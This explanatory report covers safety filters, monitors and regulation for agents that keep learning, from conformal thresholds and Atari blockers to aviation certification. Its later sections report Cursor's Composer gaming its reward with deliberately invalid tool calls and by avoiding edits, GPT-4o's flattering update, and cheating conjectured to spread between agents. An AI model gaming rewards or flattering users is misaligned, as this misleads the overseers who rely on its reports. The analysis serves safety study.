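Conformal calibration sets a filter's threshold so that the filter misses at most a chosen fraction δ of hazards. The engineer records n hazards that were not used in training, and the filter gives each a danger score. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

Mootz and colleagues had 598 recorded hazards and set δ to 0.02. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, they used the 11th lowest score as the threshold. A new hazard is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%. This limit holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier rejects more safe actions. In the test with the opaque bottle, Kim and colleagues had to make the camera-only robot stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%. With a touch sensor, the threshold was 24%.

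Strict limits require many recorded hazards. To miss at most one hazard in 1,000, the engineer needs at least 999 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the new hazard and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. This is true if they are drawn independently from the same source. Successive moments in one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Mootz and colleagues therefore took one hazard from each episode, and Seo and colleagues calibrated on whole trajectories. Seo and colleagues' guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar behaviour. They had no sample of unfamiliar situations, so they could not guarantee how many of those the detector would catch.

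Online adaptation breaks exchangeability because changing the agent's policy changes which hazards it meets. In the maze, the filter that used the world model's encoder missed about 2% of all hazards but about 15% of those caused by the block. If an update sent the ball along a route where the block caused every hazard, the miss rate would rise to about 15%, although the filter had not changed. Even without adaptation, the guarantee does not strictly cover the planner, because the researchers calibrated the filter on random actions.

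Recalibrating the threshold after each update would require new examples of hazards encountered under the updated policy. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold continually and limits the long-run average error. But it has to observe its errors to make these adjustments, and a hazard missed by a robot may result in an accident.

### False alarms when hazards are rare

In the maze data, 16.8% of actions were hazardous. With the separate safety encoder and δ at 0.02, a little over half of the filter's refusals were therefore correct. A warehouse robot might propose a hazardous action only once in 10,000. The table shows the maze filter's refusal rates applied to a million of the robot's actions, 100 of them hazardous, on the assumption that the filter misses exactly the permitted share of hazards.

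| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused | Hazards missed | False alarms | False alarms per hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28.0% | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2,800 |
| 2% | 16.1% | 2 | 161,000 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 20 | 44,000 | 550 |

The filter could block only about one safe action in 10,000 if half of its alarms are to be real at a miss rate of 2%. False alarms mostly waste time if each alarm just makes the robot brake, but a supervisor who is called for every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

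### The 2017 human-intervention study

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train agents without a single catastrophe. A person watched an agent play an Atari game in slow motion for about four and a half hours, blocking catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. A neural network, called the blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person. The catastrophes were entering a forbidden zone in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

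Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong and Space Invaders with the blocker. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level and score more points. An earlier blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer caught it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The blocker had probably been trained on few examples from that part of the screen, and the agent's search for reward led it there. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training labels, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

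They also found that the blocker had to stay on. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents kept attempting catastrophic actions while learning, but stopped completely when the researchers froze their weights and made them always take the most likely action. A policy could therefore have passed a single check and become dangerous a few updates later.

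The human time required is the time per decision multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed for training. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Examples for training the blocker take longer to collect as the agent becomes safer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents explore slowly, Saunders and colleagues estimated that at least a year of human time would be needed. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments without new techniques.

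### Warning signs inside the network

A monitor could also check the agent's network for signs of trouble, such as falling feature rank, a growing number of inactive units or unusually large policy changes. The best evidence that such signs precede failure comes from Moalla and colleagues' experiments with PPO, in which the features deteriorated gradually before performance collapsed.

An alarm triggered by falling feature rank would also have gone off in at least two of their Atari games in which performance never collapsed, so that order of events does not make rank a reliable alarm. To measure an alarm's reliability, researchers would have to fix a threshold in advance and count the false alarms and missed collapses in new training runs.

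Counting inactive units can miss the problem, as it would have for the version of PPO that kept resetting them. The size of policy changes is an even weaker signal. Policy churn would constantly set off a sensitive alarm during ordinary training, while an alarm triggered only by the extreme probability ratios of a PPO collapse may come too late to prevent it.

These measures also describe the features as a whole. If a network with 200 useful directions loses the one that separates a crouching worker from a stack of crates, its rank falls only to 199.

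### Does the monitor share the agent's blind spots?

A monitor that reads the agent's latent state cannot detect anything that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that in some systems no monitor of this kind can work for this reason. Their example has one variable that the encoder keeps and one that it discards, which grows by itself without affecting the first. The system is safe as long as the sum of the two is at most 1.

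Suppose the visible variable stays at 0. If the hidden variable is also 0, the system stays safe forever. If the hidden variable starts at 0.01 and doubles every second, it reaches 1.28 after seven seconds and the system is unsafe. The latent states and actions are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. The world model also predicts the latent state perfectly, so a monitor that checks for prediction errors would find none. A warehouse robot would have this problem if the load behind its camera slowly began to topple.

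The argument still allows some latent monitors. If the hidden variable affects the visible one, a monitor can in principle infer the hidden one. If the hidden variable settles by itself, a guarantee about the latent state can still hold with a safety margin. Suppose a filter keeps the robot's estimated clearance from people at zero or more. Model errors can push the estimate 0.1 m below zero, and the true clearance can be 0.3 m less than estimated because the encoder merges different situations. The designer then has to make the filter enforce an estimated clearance of at least 0.4 m. In tests on a simulated cart and pole, the margin for merged situations showed which encoders gave a useful guarantee, but the size of the model error did not.

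A separate encoder can remove some blind spots, as the safety encoder did in the maze. Engineers can also freeze it while the agent keeps learning, so its features keep their meaning. However, with the safety encoder, 6% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% for the filter that used the world model's encoder, perhaps because that filter stopped the ball so often. A separate encoder also needs labelled examples of each hazard.

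The agent and the monitor can still fail together even if they use separate encoders. If each misses one worker in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same worker once in 10,000. If their errors instead all come from the same crouching posture, absent from both training sets, both miss the same worker once in 100. Wang and colleagues warn of such simultaneous failures when components share representations and data.

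A separate sensor can supply information that the camera never captured, as the thermal camera did in the wax experiment. For the warehouse robot, a laser scanner could measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and feed it to the braking rule without using any learned features. The scanner would not distinguish a worker from a crate, but the robot would brake for both. A scanner mounted at ankle height would still miss a box that sticks out from a shelf above it.

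## Agents that keep learning in use: regulated equipment and language models

Aviation regulators approve only models that stop learning before they enter service, so they mostly avoid having to check a policy that keeps changing. Some software companies, by contrast, retrain language models several times a day on their customers' reactions.

### Frozen models in aviation

Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only models whose weights are frozen at the time of approval. "At this stage", EASA will not accept systems that can learn online, and applicants should confirm that theirs cannot. Issue 2 also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it does not cover even a frozen policy that an agent learned in a simulator.

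Frozen models face limits too. Aircraft engineers grade components by the consequences of a failure, from A (catastrophic) down to D (minor) and below. For now, EASA restricts networks trained on labelled examples to grade C or lower, and networks that find patterns in unlabelled data to grade D.

EASA's rules on test data are hard to reconcile with online learning. For safety-related uses, the test data must not overlap with the training data. EASA also warns that if the test leads the developer to change the model, the test data may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new set.

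Suppose a vision system makes an error on 1% of 10,000 independent test images. A standard statistical bound puts its true error rate within 1.4 percentage points of that figure, with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the model fixed before the test, so if the system then learns from its first flight, the bound does not cover the updated model.

Another kind of bound covers every model that a given network design could produce:

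gap < √[ (d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

The bound limits the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in operation. It depends on the number of training examples (N), the permitted probability that the bound fails (δ), and a measure of how flexible the network design is (d). The bound would still hold after the weights were updated, provided that the engineer measured the new model's error on the same data and operating conditions did not change. But with d = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap can be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

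*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will also start by approving only "learned" AI, whose models are not updated after deployment, rather than "learning" AI. An early case was a small grade D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot is free to ignore.

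A frozen model can still go out of date as conditions change. EASA therefore recommends checking recorded data for drift and keeping strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service. Under this arrangement, engineers collect data from operations, train a new version on the ground and test it before any aircraft uses it.

The rules are still developing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself allow online learning, since developers can train a policy by reinforcement learning and then freeze it. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had yet to respond to comments on those regulations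 in September 2026, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation.

### Reinforcement learning aboard a Cessna

Researchers have nevertheless flown a controller that learns during flight. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the tests in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*. The German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology ran them on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet with an experimental electronic control system. The researchers call these tests the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in automatic flight control for this class of aircraft.

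The controller begins with no model of the aircraft. Its task is to make the aircraft pitch or roll at a commanded rate. It first learns how small control movements change the aircraft's motion:

next change in motion ≈ F × (last change in motion) + G × (change in control position)

F and G are tables of numbers that the controller re-estimates 1,000 times a second from sensor readings, giving gradually less weight to older readings. At the published setting for pitch, a reading's weight halves after about 170 updates, so the model mostly reflects the aircraft's recent behaviour.

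The reinforcement learning part estimates the future penalty from the current situation, combining tracking errors and control effort, and picks control movements that lower it. The estimate is a quadratic function of measured quantities such as the pitch rate, not a deep network. The discount factor is 0.4, so an error three steps ahead counts for 0.4³ = 0.064 of an immediate one. The controller has no learned encoder, so the tests help separate the hazards of online adaptation from those of learned features.

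The first version learned in stages. For 20 seconds, the system moved the elevator in a set pattern and learned F and G, then it trained the controller for 40 seconds, froze all the parameters and tested the result. In the later version, all three processes ran together after the first 20 seconds, and the controller never stopped learning.

### Checks before the flights

The researchers listed 15 requirements and checked 11 of them, mostly by adapting methods used for fixed controllers. In simulations at three airspeeds, errors were larger at low speed. The team reduced this variation by making the penalty for tracking errors depend on the pressure of the airflow. Changing the discount factor and the error penalty by 10%, and the rate of forgetting by 1%, altered performance smoothly, with no sudden failures.

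They also used a genetic algorithm to find the combination of aircraft properties that the controller handled worst in simulation, varying properties such as balance, inertia and the effectiveness of the control surfaces. They then retuned the controller on that simulated aircraft. Repeating this cycle tests an adaptive controller more severely than randomly selected conditions would. But the search changed control effectiveness by no more than 10%, while the frozen stabilator in the F-15 tests halved the response to a pitch command.

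The team had planned to test the real flight computer by connecting it to a simulated aircraft, but the simulation was not available in the necessary form. They relied instead on simulations of the controller's software and on ground tests with the aircraft itself.

### Results in the air

The aircraft flew 36 trials in three campaigns, and 29 met the researchers' specifications.

| Campaign | Trials | Outside specification | What went wrong |
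|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two learned models had the wrong signs, one trial had oscillations in roll, and one left level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The aircraft left level flight after too short a learning phase |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | The crew extended the flaps to 40° while the controller was learning |

Learning the wrong sign for an effect is dangerous. If the docking robot learned that its wheels ran backwards, it would try to correct a 2 m error by moving away from the dock. With a gain of 0.5, its successive errors would be 2, 3 and 4.5 m. In one of the two Cessna trials with this fault, the researchers recorded that the controller's commands were inverted. They could diagnose the fault because each number in the model describes a physical relationship. It would be harder for an engineer to read the sign of an effect from the weights of a deep network.

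The continuously learning version performed well in most of its trials. It tracked roll commands with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15°. It also tracked them at 40°, with only slight oscillation, when the crew set the flaps before switching it on. While the controller was running, it handled all four trials in which the crew lowered the landing gear or moved the flaps to 15° and back, but failed both trials in which the crew continued to 40°.

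Konatala and colleagues conclude that the flights validated the controller's ability to adapt to different configurations. Their results support this for the smaller changes. The full-flap results show that a controller can handle a condition it starts in and still fail when the same condition arises during operation.

The pass criteria were also lenient in places. Two trials passed despite what the researchers describe as an oscillatory response, and the requirement on overshoot and response speed was not checked. The researchers left turbulence, engine failure and handling quality for future work. The tests show that online learning can fly an aircraft in calm conditions, but they do not yet show that it makes a damaged aircraft safer, even though the controller's main purpose is to cope with unexpected faults.

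### Approving changes before they happen

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, allows continued learning even in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its own future inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loop. The warehouse robot could create one by avoiding an aisle and then learning only from the aisles it still uses.

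Recital 155, which explains the law's purpose, presents monitoring after sale as the way to deal promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, a change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A system that changes in other ways as it learns may need a new assessment.

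As adopted, the Act applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. According to EASA (2026), Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and the agency wrote its proposed AI regulations in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15.

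The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

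Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fresh test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Retraining the program to detect tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, as well as versions that adapt to a particular hospital, so a device could in principle keep learning after approval. But the plan has to specify in advance how to test each update, and updating every few seconds would leave no time to collect fresh X-rays and confirm the diagnoses.

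A change control plan resembles SafeAdapt's certified box of weights, since both approve a set of future changes at once. But SafeAdapt proves a property of every set of weights in the box, while a plan relies on testing each new version. The plan can therefore cover large networks and complicated tasks, though it misses any failure that its tests do not measure.

### Language models that learn from live use

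Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of its own use of reinforcement learning from live use of its products. The first, from September 2025, describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor released a version of the model, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and updated the weights. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

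Cursor illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The company reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

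The data have to be recent because this kind of update, like PPO's, assumes that the current policy generated them. The training method therefore depends on frequent releases. A company that waited a month for a full safety review would have to train on data from an outdated policy or change the algorithm.

In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. The company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it checked the new version for significant losses of performance using automated tests, including its own programming benchmark. In comparisons on live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits remained in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner.

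These gains are modest, but they concern real work. Live training removes any mismatch between simulated and real users. The published measures cover usefulness and speed, but not whether the updates made the model more or less likely to write insecure code or exceed its instructions.

### Reward hacking in the live system

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Cursor reported two cases in its model Composer, which uses tools to do things like read files and run commands. In one, training originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail.

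For example, suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken request earns 0, so the broken request is the better choice. Cursor removed this incentive by counting broken requests as failures.

The second case was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, and it edited code far less often. Such questions are often appropriate, so banning them would not have solved the problem. The company noticed the drop in edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

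Cursor argues that live use helps to expose such tricks, because real users complain when a model does not do its job, while a simulated test has no users to complain. This is a fair point about tricks that frustrate users, as both of Composer's did, but it does not cover behaviour that users like and should not get.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said several changes may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. This was an ordinary release rather than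 continuous learning. On a faster update schedule, similar problems would be easier to miss because expert testers would have only hours to notice them.

### How a safety test loses its value

Developers test a language model before release for dangerous abilities and for signs that it deceives users or evades oversight. If the model then continues to learn, those results apply only to the earlier version, just as a proof about a network applies only to the network before an update. The tests are weaker evidence than a proof even before the update, because they sample a tiny share of possible conversations. The developer has no bound on how much an update can change the model's behaviour in the rest.

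Learning in use can change the abilities that a safety case depends on. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot yet carry out a long cyberattack. Months of practice on customers' software could give the model that ability without any new release that the public would notice. Training can also change what the model tends to do, as it did when Composer began to avoid edits.

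Repeating the tests for every version helps, but small risks add up. A model updated every five hours would go through 144 updates in 30 days. If each update had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the automated tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in those 30 days would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76%. The 1% is only an illustration, and later updates may remove some faults. A fault would also matter only if it persisted or did damage quickly.

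The tests may also lose value if the developer reuses them each time. The developer keeps the versions that pass and discards the others, so over many rounds the process selects for models that do well on those particular tests. EASA's rule that a developer may need a new test set after changing a model addresses this effect. For a language model, the equivalent would be a set of private tests that the company never uses to choose between versions.

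An assistant's behavior can change even if its weights do not, because it may store notes about each customer and read them in later conversations. As with a robot's memory, testing the assistant without notes does not show how a copy with a year of notes will behave. A developer could test a sample of copies with their notes, but the notes contain customers' private information, and there may be millions of copies.

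Continued learning also has safety benefits. A developer who discovers a harmful behaviour can correct it within hours instead of waiting for the next large release. People can teach an assistant about a rule or preference that its designers never considered. Developers may get some warning of new abilities, because a model that learns gradually in use develops them in view of users and monitors rather than all at once between releases. A frozen model can also become unsafe when the world around it changes, as EASA recognises in its advice on drift.

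These benefits depend on the developer being able to detect and undo a bad update. The developer can keep every version of the weights and return to an earlier one, as OpenAI did. A lesson that has spread through the notes of many separate copies would be harder to undo.

### How cheating might spread between agents

Language models increasingly work in teams, where one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Reward hacking might spread through such a team if an agent that is exposed to another's successful hack copies it, and perhaps goes on to hack other tasks.

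In these experiments, the agents' context changed but their weights did not. Each agent responded to what it had seen a teammate do, so the cheating could spread without training. A developer could therefore check that every agent in a team runs the approved weights and still miss the change in behaviour. Vaid's result differs from Cursor's, where reward gradually altered the model itself.

Blocking one agent's cheat might not stop it from spreading, because other agents on the team may still copy the idea if they can read the attempt. Having the monitor remove the attempt from the shared record might work better, although people investigating the incident would need to keep a copy elsewhere.

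Clearing an agent's context should remove a habit that exists only there. This would not be enough if a company used the team's records for reinforcement learning and the accepted cheats earned a reward. The update would make even a new agent more likely to cheat, though it had never seen a teammate do it. Cursor's reports show that reward can teach a model such tricks in live use, but the spread from one agent to another is conjecture.
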